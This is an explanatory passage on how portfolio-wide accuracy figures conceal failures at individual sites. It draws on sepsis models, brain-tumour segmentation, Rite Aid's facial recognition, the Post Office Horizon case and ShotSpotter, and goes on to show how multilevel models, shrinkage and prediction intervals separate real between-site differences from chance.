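Even a figure for a single hospital is an average over its departments. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues developed a different sepsis model, BIAlert, at a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca, Spain. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), they reported that its AUROC there was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on other medical wards and 0.857 in intensive care. This range is slightly wider than the range across the four American health systems, although the intensive-care figure is uncertain.

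Simpler scoring rules varied more. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff calculate from measurements such as pulse and temperature, had an AUROC of 0.79 in the emergency department and 0.46 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so abnormal readings there don't distinguish the patients with sepsis.

The researchers also checked 61 measurements one at a time. In the emergency department, 58 of them differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with 23 in intensive care. Sample size may explain part of this gap, since small differences are harder to establish in a department with fewer patients. More surprisingly, the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, showed no significant link with sepsis across the whole hospital but a significant one in eight of the nine departments. A developer who chose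 a model's inputs from the pooled data might have left the scale out.

Borges-Sa and colleagues see their results as a sign of robustness because BIAlert outperformed every alternative they tried in all four settings. That is a good reason to prefer it, but an intensive-care doctor who relied on the hospital-wide AUROC of 0.95 would still misjudge how well it works in intensive care. The Epic model showed the same pattern at Mass General Brigham, where its prediction-level AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

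### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

Sepsis models depend heavily on how each hospital keeps its records. Programs that read medical images might seem easier to move between hospitals, and a large international competition tested this. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which programs had to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The organisers evaluated 41 programs on scans from 32 institutions on six continents. Most institutions ran the programs on their own computers, so they could take part without making their patients' scans public.

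The organisers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the program's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 points of the image and they share 90, the score is 180/200, or 0.9. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Two experts' outlines of the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other.

By that standard the programs did well on average. The top-ranked program had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions. But scores were lower at several others, including those numbered 10, 11, 16 and 30, and the weakest results were usually for the core of the tumour and the part that lights up with contrast dye. Zenk and colleagues call the drops in the institutions' mean scores moderate. The failures on individual patients were more serious and occurred even at institutions that had supplied training scans.

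The best programs scored about the same as each other at any one institution, but their scores varied much more from one institution to the next. A hospital with poor results would therefore have gained little by switching to another leading program. The poor results probably came from its scans, its patients or the expert outlines used to score the programs.

The organisers looked at the worst cases among the scans they could see. Programs had mistaken signs of other diseases for swelling around the tumour, missed small spots of tumour separate from the main mass, and marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue. Some of the reference outlines used to score the programs were also wrong. Of 1,201 patients from 16 institutions, 125 (10.4%) had major errors in their data, such as empty outlines, duplicate scans or blood marked as tumour. Removing these patients did not change the results significantly,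 perhaps because the training data contained similar mistakes.

Zenk and colleagues could not fully explain why particular institutions did badly, because privacy rules often prevented access to details of patients and scans. Technical problems also meant that five institutions could run only some of the programs, and the organisers excluded four institutions from the ranking for this reason. The average therefore leaves out hospitals where the software won't run, although this is also a kind of failure.

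### Where the differences come from

The problem has existed since the field began. In 1961, the American physician Homer Warner introduced a program that diagnosed disease by combining probabilities, and it failed when other researchers tried it on patients from elsewhere. Developers can prevent some of these failures, such as those that occur when a model has memorised quirks of its training data, but others arise from the way hospitals work.

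Differences in definition are among the easiest causes to overlook. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same patients using three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition American health officials use for surveillance, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.94 with one based on hospital quality reporting rules. Changing the definition made almost as much difference as moving between the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. A low score at one hospital may therefore reflect only a different definition of sepsis.

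The remaining causes are easiest to see by following a single measurement, such as blood lactate, which often rises in sepsis.

Hospitals differ in how many patients have sepsis and in what causes it. An elderly population, a cancer centre or a busy surgical department will each bring a different mix of cases, some harder to recognise than others. Hospitals also differ in what raises lactate in patients who don't have sepsis.

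When a doctor has to order the test, they usually do so because something looks wrong, so the mere existence of a result can be a sign to the model that a doctor is worried. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the existence of a result carries no information. The evidence from Dutta and colleagues that this matters is mixed. When they used only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but it did not fall when they used only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics.

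A laboratory's equipment and chemicals affect its test results, just as the make of a scanner affects an X-ray. Two hospitals can also record the same test under different codes or in different units, and a model built to read one code will treat a result filed under the other as missing. Workflow determines when the result arrives. The share of sepsis cases without a blood count in the first hour ranged from 10% to 30% across the four systems, and Wong and colleagues link such gaps to differences in routines, patient numbers and access to laboratories.

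Fine-tuning lets a model learn these local habits, but a model that depends on them can fail when they change. The patients can change as well. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, describes how alerts from the Epic model jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients. A test from 2019 would have been a poor guide to how the model would behave at those hospitals in 2020.

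### Models that held up

Some models' performance varies much less between hospitals. Mass General Brigham trained a single model on records from across its hospitals, all nine of which use the same record software. The model's AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. SepsisWatch, another sepsis model, had AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites of Summa Health, a health system in Ohio.

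These results show that large differences between hospitals are not inevitable, at least within one organisation. However, the alerts' PPV could still differ widely, even with equal AUROCs, because sepsis was more than four times as common at Mass General Brigham's academic hospitals as at its critical access hospitals. The figures are also grouped by three types of hospital, so poor performance at one of the five community hospitals could go unnoticed.

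Evidence from unrelated hospitals is more mixed. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained models at each of ten large American hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested each model at the other nine. The AUROC typically fell by only 0.018, but it rose in more than a quarter of the tests and fell by at least 0.065 in another quarter.

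Calibration transferred less well between hospitals. Singh and colleagues measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The median was 0.85, which means the models tended to overstate high risks and understate low ones. At a new hospital, such a model may rank patients acceptably but give risks that doctors shouldn't take literally.

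The largest comparison, in *COMBIO* (2026), tests a short formula that combines routine blood results and is much simpler than the Epic model. For sepsis, the formula's median AUROC across 125 American hospitals was 0.721, and the middle half of hospitals scored between 0.693 and 0.745. That range is narrow, and some of the variation is due to chance. But the formula is mediocre at nearly every hospital, so consistency alone is not a reason to choose it. The range also excludes the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals, which would include any where the formula fails.

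## Failures at single shops, post offices and cities

Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, so researchers can compare how well a model works at each hospital. Shops, post offices and police forces seldom keep an equivalent record. Most evidence about failures at their individual sites comes from regulators, courts and city auditors. Their documents cover facial recognition in an American pharmacy chain, the accounting system of the UK Post Office, and a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. The Post Office system was conventional software, not machine learning, but the Post Office defended it with an average over millions of accounts.

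### Rite Aid's watchlist

From at least 2012 until 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its American shops to spot people it suspected of earlier crimes there. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in 2023 and announced a proposed settlement at the same time, so what follows are allegations that no court has tested.

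Shop staff added photographs to a watchlist that grew to tens of thousands of people. Many were of poor quality, such as stills from security cameras or snapshots from an employee's phone. The system alerted staff when it matched a customer to a photograph. Staff had instructions to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

Nobody had calculated an accuracy figure for Rite Aid's system, either for the whole chain or for any single shop, so this is not a case of a good average hiding bad shops. The FTC says the company never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system, and that the vendor expressly declined to vouch for the system's accuracy. Rite Aid did not track false matches either.

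In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single photograph, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. That is about seven alerts per shop, which staff at any one shop could have mistaken for visits by a persistent shoplifter. Pooling data usually hides a failing site, but here a simple count across all the shops would have exposed the error, because nobody visits 130 shops across the country in five days.

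A mistake at one shop could also cause failures at others. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a photograph that produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, nearly 5% of the chain's total. About 99% of those alerts were in the Los Angeles area, so the Bronx staff had little chance of noticing the problem.

Even a very good average accuracy would not have spared a shop with such a long watchlist from frequent false alerts. Suppose a system wrongly matches a face to a photograph only once in a million comparisons, so that a vendor can truthfully advertise 99.9999% accuracy. If the list has 20,000 photographs, about 2% of customers who are not on it will match at least one. A shop with 500 such customers a day would get ten false alerts. If the system also correctly recognises one person who is on the list, ten of the day's 11 alerts are wrong.

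According to the FTC's press release, false matches were more likely at Rite Aid shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the shops with facial recognition were, according to figures from the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF. Shops in other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. An accuracy test on a cross-section of all Rite Aid's customers would have made the system look more accurate than it was in the shops that used it.

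The proposed settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and requires it to delete the photographs and any models derived from them.

### An average over three million branch accounts

The Post Office introduced Horizon in all its branches in 2000. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, recorded every sale and payment on it. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall.

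A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued, arguing that faults in Horizon had created shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office blamed carelessness, error or crime, and maintained that Horizon was robust. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes the statistical argument for that position. The system had produced about 3 million monthly branch accounts and handled around 6 million transactions a day, and the known bugs had affected very few of them. Robert Worden, the Post Office's computing expert, estimated that bugs could explain at most 0.4% of the £18.7 million in losses the claimants complained of.

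The calculation's weak point is that it spreads false shortfalls evenly across all accounts, as a simplified version with invented figures shows. Suppose bugs caused £2 million of false shortfalls across the 3 million accounts, or 67p per account. If each of the 555 claimants ran a branch for five years, they produced 33,300 monthly accounts, so their expected share is about £22,000, or 0.1% of £18.7 million. But if the same bugs had affected only the claimants, their share would be the full £2 million, or 11%, about 90 times as high.

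Worden's own calculation was more elaborate and allowed for busy branches having more opportunities to hit a bug, but it still assumed that the claimants' branches were otherwise no more prone to bugs than the rest. Fraser rejected this assumption because the claimants were not a random sample of sub-postmasters. They had joined the case because they believed that Horizon had caused errors in their accounts.

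### Why a rare fault can still be the likely explanation

A low average error rate answers the question of how often a bug will affect an account picked at random. The sub-postmasters needed the answer to a different question: given that this account has a shortfall nobody can explain, how likely is it that a bug caused it? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two. Let b be the share of all accounts in which a bug creates an unexplained shortfall, and h the share in which something else does, such as theft or a miscount. Leaving aside accounts with both problems,

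probability that a bug caused the shortfall = b / (b + h)

In the illustration below, a bug creates a shortfall in 300 of the 3 million accounts, or one in 10,000. Only the number of unexplained shortfalls from other causes varies.

| Shortfalls caused by bugs | Unexplained shortfalls from other causes | Probability that a bug caused a given shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | 33% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 9% |
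| 300 | 30,000 | 1% |

In every row, 99.99% of Horizon accounts are free of such bugs, yet the probability ranges from 1% to 33%. Adding another 3 million trouble-free accounts would halve the average error rate but leave all three probabilities unchanged, because the formula doesn't include accounts without a shortfall.

The last row shows that the Post Office could have been right about most shortfalls. If people made mistakes or stole 100 times as often as Horizon failed, a bug would be an unlikely explanation for a typical shortfall. But we can't work out that ratio from the number of transactions Horizon processed correctly. Someone has to investigate what caused a set of shortfalls.

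The details of a shortfall can also change the probability that a bug caused it. One Horizon bug doubled the value of a reversal, the entry that cancels an earlier transaction. Suppose, starting from the last row, that 90% of the shortfalls caused by bugs exactly match a reversal made in the same period, compared with 1% of the others. Then 270 shortfalls caused by bugs and 300 from other causes match a reversal, so bugs caused 47% of the matching shortfalls. A sub-postmaster who could point to the matching entry would have a strong case, even though the average error rate had not changed.

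### Lightning that strikes five times

In court, the Post Office's barrister argued that bugs, like lightning, hit only a few people, so the law of averages gives a fair idea of anyone's risk. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to hit one person five times. He recalled that the Dalmellington bug had hit one branch five times. That bug affected sub-postmasters who also ran an outreach branch, a small additional service away from their main premises.

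The judgment's figure of three million monthly accounts over about 18 years implies roughly 14,000 branches at a time, and the Dalmellington bug struck about 116 times. If it had struck branches at random, the chance of any branch being hit five times would have been less than one in 100 million. The bug evidently depended on how a branch worked. Branches without an outreach service had practically no risk from it and those with one had a much higher risk, so the average did not describe the risk at either kind of branch.

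Other faults were just as limited in reach. Some affected foreign currency transactions, and one arose only when somebody was logged in at two terminals at once. The Callendar Square bug hit at least 30 branches, or about 0.2% of the network. It had probably existed since 2000 but was not identified until 2005, even though, according to an internal document, it "affects a number of sites most weeks". The Dalmellington bug also went undiscovered for five years.

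Fraser concluded that the Post Office could not use the law of averages in the way it proposed. Even a sound version of the calculation would need the total number of bugs, how often each had occurred and how much each incident had cost, and nobody had those figures. Even with those figures, it would give only the chance that some sub-postmaster or other had been affected. It also did not help to point out that £18.7 million was tiny compared with all the business that had passed through Horizon.

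Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, according to the Post Office Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. The version of Horizon used until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and its successor was only slightly better, though the version in use by the time of the trial was far more reliable. Fraser did not decide which of the claimants' losses came from bugs, which would have required looking at their branches one by one.

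### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter uses outdoor sensors to detect gunfire. Software picks out possible gunshots and locates them, and then an employee of the company listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, serves more than 170 police departments. It has advertised 97% accuracy across all its customers, including a false positive rate of 0.5%.

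The company hired consultants to check the claim. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) examined 270,367 alerts from 2022 and confirmed an accuracy of 97.63%, with false alerts making up 0.36%. The figure is so high because an alert counts as correct unless the police report a possible error and the company's review agrees with them. If officers find nothing at the scene and leave for the next call without reporting an error, the alert still counts as correct.

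The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* followed up on the 940 alerts that police received in June 2023.

| Result of police visit, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

The unfounded alerts alone are 14 times the rate that Edgeworth reported for all customers. In the eight months that the auditors sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts led to a confirmed shooting. The auditors had picked one of those months because performance was poor, but police data obtained by the legal aid organisation Brooklyn Defenders show a similar rate, about 17%, over nine years. In Chicago, a MacArthur Justice Center study cited in a University of Michigan (2026) briefing found that 89% of alerts led police to no gun-related crime.

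SoundThinking (2024) called the New York audit "gravely flawed". The company mainly objected that a lack of evidence does not prove that nobody fired a gun. Revolvers don't eject cartridge cases, people who shoot from cars take theirs with them, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings of five unconfirmed incidents in which, it said, even an untrained listener could hear shots. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* similarly objects that a missing police report is not a measure of accuracy.

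The objection is sound, but it also applies to the 97%. The PPV in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was real gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were. The range can't be narrowed from the records, and the company assumes the favourable end of it in its figure. Five chosen recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts are genuine, but not what proportion. Independent listeners could estimate the proportion from a random sample, particularly if the sample also included sounds with a known cause.

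Comparisons between cities are harder still, because police forces sort their results differently. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that police had closed 25% of alerts as unfounded, five times New York's share. Pittsburgh officers may use that label for calls that New York would record as unconfirmed, so the gap doesn't show that ShotSpotter works five times worse in Pittsburgh. Pittsburgh police also judged 24% of emergency calls about gunfire to be unfounded, so the alerts were about as reliable as calls from the public. The report generously describes 63% of alerts as "productive", though most of those ended with a note that no report was needed and only 16% led to a report.

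A city might reasonably accept many wasted journeys if the alerts get help to victims sooner. New York's auditors found that officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after an emergency call. But police also spent 427 hours in one month on alerts they could not confirm.

### What the all-customer figure leaves out

Edgeworth Analytics recognised that some police forces report errors less often than others. In an earlier edition of its audit, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), it removed the tenth of customers that reported least, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Because the share of errors was small to begin with, it still rose by more than a quarter in 2019, from 2.6% to 3.4%, when Edgeworth excluded those customers and new or trial accounts.

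The test also can't detect a reporting habit that all police departments share. If every department reported only one false alert in ten, the true rate would be ten times the published one, and removing the least active departments would not reveal the error. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue more broadly that the company's method for producing these figures lacks scientific rigour.

Edgeworth also reassures readers that no single customer has much influence on the overall result. This means that the overall result would barely change if the system failed in one city. Manhattan received 1,518 alerts in 2022, 0.6% of the company's total. If every one had been wrong, the company's overall accuracy would have dropped by about half a percentage point.

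### Manhattan and the other boroughs

New York provides better evidence of differences between sites, because its contract requires a separate result for each of its five boroughs. SoundThinking says other cities usually get one figure for their whole coverage area. Since 2022, New York has been entitled to a refund if performance in any borough is below 90% in at least two months of a quarter. The company's reply to the audit lists the monthly results from January 2022 to June 2024. The bottom row of the table is an estimate of the single figure for the whole city, with each borough weighted by the area covered.

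| | Area covered (square miles) | Months below 90%, out of 30 | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 7.4 | 12 | 78% |
| Staten Island | 6.8 | 5 | 81% |
| Bronx | 18.0 | 4 | 86% |
| Brooklyn | 38.2 | 1 | 86% |
| Queens | 19.9 | 1 | 85% |
| Whole city (estimate) | 90.3 | 1 | 86% |

Manhattan missed the target in 12 different months, but the citywide figure would have missed it in only one. In February 2022, Manhattan was at 78%, while the citywide figure would have been about 93%. SoundThinking refunded $90,756 over the period for poor results in Manhattan and Staten Island, but it would probably have refunded nothing under a single citywide target.

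The borough results are themselves too flattering, because of what the contract measures:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds)

This resembles sensitivity, but it treats every alert as a real shooting, so false alarms raise the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 shootings that the system had missed or dismissed, for a score of 105/135, or 78%. If the company had sent another 165 false alerts, the score would have been 270/300, or 90%, which was the target.

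The formula also counts alerts as successes without confirmation, but counts a missed shooting only if police confirmed it. In 2022, Manhattan's 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or dismissed shootings give a score of 88%. If between 8% and 20% of those alerts led to confirmed shootings, as in the auditors' citywide sample, ShotSpotter detected only about 36% to 59% of Manhattan's confirmed shootings. This estimate is rough, since Manhattan's confirmation rate may differ from the city's, but it includes only confirmed shootings, whether detected or missed.

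The dispute continued when the city came to renew the contract. The New York City Comptroller's office complained in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that SoundThinking has an incentive to send too many alerts because it pays no penalty for false ones. The company answered that its contracts contain strict standards and penalties. Both statements can be true because the penalties apply to missed gunfire.

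### Who reported errors, and who compared the sites

In all three cases, an error left a record only if someone at the site reported it, and reporting was difficult or unrewarding. A later version of Rite Aid's system let staff mark an alert as a "bad match". The company required them to do so but, according to the FTC, never made sure that they did. The customers staff had wrongly accused had no part in the process. Sub-postmasters could not record in Horizon that they disputed a figure. They had to telephone a helpline, and the disputed figure stayed in the accounts. They could also see their own transaction records for only 42 days, later 60, while the Post Office could obtain full audit data from Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon.

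The way the Post Office classified bugs also hid errors. It called a bug's effect on a branch's accounts "transient", rather than lasting, if staff had later issued a correction. By that standard, even the Callendar Square bug was transient. Fraser objected that the accounts were wrong until the correction arrived, and that the Dalmellington bug had put one branch out by about £25,000. The corrections could be wrong too. The Post Office issued about 2,000 a week, and sub-postmasters successfully challenged 23% of them, according to the inquiry's summary.

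The data for comparing sites generally existed. Rite Aid's system recorded which shop each alert came from. Edgeworth obtained ShotSpotter's alert counts by location, but its published audits contain no results for individual cities. Fujitsu kept logs of known errors in Horizon. During the litigation, the Post Office first denied that these logs existed, then called them irrelevant, and finally said they were not under its control.

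New York's police did routinely receive separate results. SoundThinking responded to low scores in Manhattan by moving or replacing sensors in Harlem, where it blamed noise, dense building and the type of construction. Manhattan missed its target in eight months of 2022 and only two of 2023. The sensors may well have improved, but under the contract's formula, a rise in false alarms would also have raised the score.

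## Multilevel models: separating real differences between sites from noise

New York's police received a separate ShotSpotter score for each borough, but a list of site results does not show which differences between sites are real. Suppose that in one year a sepsis system catches 85% of cases across a hospital group but only 12 of 20 (60%) at one hospital. The system may work badly there, or the low rate may be due to chance.

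Complete pooling applies the group's figure to every hospital, so this hospital's estimate is 85%, which is right only if the hospitals do not differ. Separate analysis uses only each hospital's own cases, so the estimate here is 60%, even though 20 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects model, gives an answer between the two. It estimates how much the sites really differ and uses that estimate to set the weight given to each site's own result.

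### The model

For site j, let nⱼ be the number of true cases and yⱼ the number that the system catches. Let pⱼ be the site's true sensitivity, meaning the share the system would catch there over a very long period under the same conditions. The model has three lines:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) = μ + uⱼ

uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The sign ~ means "follows this distribution". In the first line, the system catches each of the nⱼ cases with probability pⱼ, so the number caught varies by chance. The other two lines describe the sites. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the logit of 85% is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Logits can take any value, so adding a site's departure to the overall level always gives a sensitivity between 0% and 100%.

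Here μ is the logit of sensitivity at a typical site, and uⱼ is the amount by which site j's logit is above or below μ. The between-site standard deviation, τ, measures how large these differences usually are. If τ is zero, all sites have the same sensitivity and the model is equivalent to complete pooling. As τ becomes very large, the model approaches a separate analysis of each site.

With a typical sensitivity of 85% and a τ of 0.7, 95% of sites should have logits within 1.96 × 0.7 = 1.37 of 1.73. Converted back to percentages, that is a range from about 59% to 96%. So one site in 40 catches fewer than 59% of its cases, even though the typical site catches 85%. (The plain average over sites is slightly lower, about 83%, because bad sites fall further below 85% than good ones can rise above it.)

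To estimate τ, an analyst has to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance observed between sites. If sites have 40 cases each and a sensitivity of about 85%, chance alone gives their logits a variance of 1/(40 × 0.85 × 0.15), or 0.20. If the observed logits have a variance of 0.69, real differences account for about 0.49, and τ is its square root, 0.7. Statistical software refines this calculation by estimating μ, τ and all the site departures together and allowing for sites of different sizes.

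### Shrinkage

The model's estimate for a site is a weighted average of the site's own result and the overall level. Write qⱼ for the observed sensitivity, yⱼ/nⱼ. On the logit scale,

estimate for site j = Bⱼ × logit(qⱼ) + (1 − Bⱼ) × μ

where Bⱼ = τ² / (τ² + sⱼ²) and sⱼ² = 1 / (nⱼqⱼ(1 − qⱼ))

Here sⱼ² is the variance that chance adds to the site's result. It falls as the number of cases rises, so Bⱼ approaches 1 and the estimate stays close to the site's own figure. At a site with few cases, Bⱼ is smaller and the estimate moves further towards the overall level. This movement is called shrinkage.

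| Cases caught | Complete pooling | Separate analysis | Chance variance (sⱼ²) | Weight on own result (Bⱼ) | Multilevel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 85% | 60% | 0.208 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 85% | 60% | 0.021 | 0.96 | 61% |

The two hospitals recorded the same percentage, but there is ten times as much evidence that the larger one differs from the rest. The estimate for the smaller hospital is still uncertain, with a 95% range of about 51% to 83%, compared with 38% to 79% based on its own result alone. An analyst can use the same calculation to work out the probability that the hospital falls below a required standard.

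Shrinkage also lowers estimates that are too high. If a hospital catches 20 of 20 cases, analyzing it separately gives a sensitivity of 100%. The formula doesn't work here because the logit of 100% is infinite, but the full model gives an estimate of about 92%.

Sites in real portfolios need very different amounts of shrinkage. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) examines deaths after heart bypass surgery at 31 New York hospitals, where the variance due to chance differed between hospitals by a factor of more than 20.

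In the running example, when sites have 20 cases each and sensitivities near 85%, the typical error in a site's estimated sensitivity is about 9 percentage points with complete pooling, 8 with separate analysis and 6 with the multilevel model. With 200 cases per site, the errors are about 9, 2.5 and 2.4 points, so shrinkage barely improves on separate analysis.

Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, found the same pattern for calibration. They generated artificial patients from the records of ten hospitals and tried to recover each hospital's true calibration curve for a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. When samples were small, a multilevel model came closest or tied. With more than 500 malignant tumours per hospital, curves fitted separately to each hospital did better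 in one of the two sets of simulations, the one with the more complicated pattern of true risks.

These gains are averages over all sites, and a failing site may not benefit. If a hospital's true sensitivity is 60% and it has 20 cases a year, its multilevel estimate will average about 69%, because the model attributes part of every shortfall to chance. The model reduces error across the portfolio by overestimating sensitivity at the worst small sites and underestimating it at the best ones. A report on individual sites should therefore print each site's raw counts beside the shrunken estimate.

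### The average site and the next site

A hospital that is considering an AI system needs to know how well the system is likely to work there. A confidence interval for the average does not answer this, since it shows only how precisely researchers know the mean. A prediction interval for a new site also includes the differences between sites. If m is the estimated mean and SE its standard error,

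95% confidence interval = m ± t × SE

95% prediction interval = m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many sites and larger when there are few.

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined 34 studies of sepsis models. The pooled AUROC was 0.913, with a confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983. On the logit scale, the mean is 2.35, τ² is 0.665 and the standard error works out at about 0.14, so almost all the width of the prediction interval comes from variation between studies (τ).

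More studies would narrow the confidence interval but not the prediction interval. With four times as many studies and the same τ, the confidence interval would run from about 0.90 to 0.92, while the prediction interval would still run from about 0.68 to 0.98. A reader who mistook the original confidence interval for a forecast would expect at least 0.88 in a new hospital, although 0.70 would not be unusual.

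Each data point in this analysis is a study, not a site. One study used records from 461 American hospitals and another had 142 patients, but each contributed one AUROC. The studies also tested different models, which predicted sepsis anywhere from one to 48 hours ahead. τ therefore combines differences between hospitals with differences between products and research methods, so it could overstate how much a single product's performance would vary between hospitals. It could also miss variation, because the AUROC for the 461 hospitals is a portfolio average.

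Many of the studies also reused the same public intensive-care records. When Lee and colleagues kept only one study from each public collection, 22 remained and the prediction interval barely changed, running from 0.683 to 0.985. The pooled mean may well be too high, because most of the studies tested a model on data like those used to build it, and the researchers often took the best model from each study.

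The units are actual sites in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016), which examined QRISK2 in 364 general practices. British doctors use this formula to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its average C statistic, which is equivalent to the AUROC, was 0.83. The confidence interval for that average ran from 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88. The prediction interval implies a τ of roughly 0.2 on the logit scale, about a quarter of the figure for the sepsis studies. The developers of QRISK2 and the independent researchers who first checked it had both reported results only for all practices together.

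Calibration can vary even more. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, which researchers tested in 12 studies. On average it predicted 1.02 times the true number of cases, but the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72. In a new population, the model might therefore predict fewer than half the true number of cases or more than twice as many.

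Because of results like these, Barreñada and colleagues advise researchers not to write that a model "was well calibrated" based on an average curve, unless they add that the statement applies only to the average.

### Adding site characteristics

A multilevel model can also help to explain why sites differ. Suppose half the hospitals in the group have an older laboratory system that delivers results late. Let zⱼ be 1 for those hospitals and 0 for the others. The second line of the model becomes

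logit(pⱼ) = μ + γzⱼ + uⱼ

where γ is the difference associated with the older system. If γ is −1, typical sensitivity might be 90% at hospitals with the newer system and 77% at those with the older one. This difference would account for about half of the original variance between sites and reduce τ from 0.7 to about 0.5. The remaining τ measures the differences that the laboratory system doesn't explain.

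The added term also changes the level towards which each site's estimate shrinks. With a remaining τ of about 0.5, a hospital that caught 12 of 20 cases gets an estimate of 69% if it has the older system and 78% if it has the newer one. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the model's assumptions about similar hospitals. Anyone who publishes such estimates should say which characteristics the model includes.

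Riley and colleagues applied this method to QRISK2 and found that its C statistic was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers. They suggest that patients in those practices may resemble one another more, which would make them harder to rank by risk. Because the finding compares practices, not individual patients, it would be an ecological fallacy to conclude that QRISK2 ranks smokers poorly.

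The effect of a patient's characteristics can vary between sites too. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if patient i at site j is in intensive care and 0 otherwise. Then

logit(pᵢⱼ) = μ + uⱼ + (β + vⱼ)xᵢⱼ

Here β is the typical effect of being in intensive care, and vⱼ is the difference between the effect at site j and β. Statisticians call uⱼ a random intercept and vⱼ a random slope. Suppose β is −0.5 and the vⱼ have a standard deviation of 0.4. At a typical hospital, sensitivity is 85% on the wards and 77% in intensive care. At a hospital where vⱼ is two standard deviations below average, sensitivity is still 85% on the wards but only 61% in intensive care. A model without the random slope would use the same effect, β, at every site.

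Letting the baseline vary by site can also correct a prediction model. Riley and colleagues report on a model that predicts deaths from breast cancer, tested in eight countries. The prediction interval for its calibration slope, which should be 1, ran from 0.41 to 1.58. When researchers re-estimated the underlying death rate for each country without changing the rest of the model, the interval narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08. But this correction requires local outcomes, so a site can't make it when it first starts using the model.

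### Testing on sites the model has never seen

Developers often test a model by setting aside a random sample of patients. Since patients from the same hospital appear in both the training and test data, a model that has learned a hospital's quirks can score higher by using them. Leave-one-site-out testing, which medical statisticians call internal-external cross-validation, prevents this.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for testing how a model performs at new sites. The developers build the final model from all the data. They then remove one site, repeat every step of the model-building on the remaining sites, and test the resulting model on the site they removed. They do this for each site in turn, then combine the results in a multilevel analysis, which gives an average, a τ and a prediction interval.

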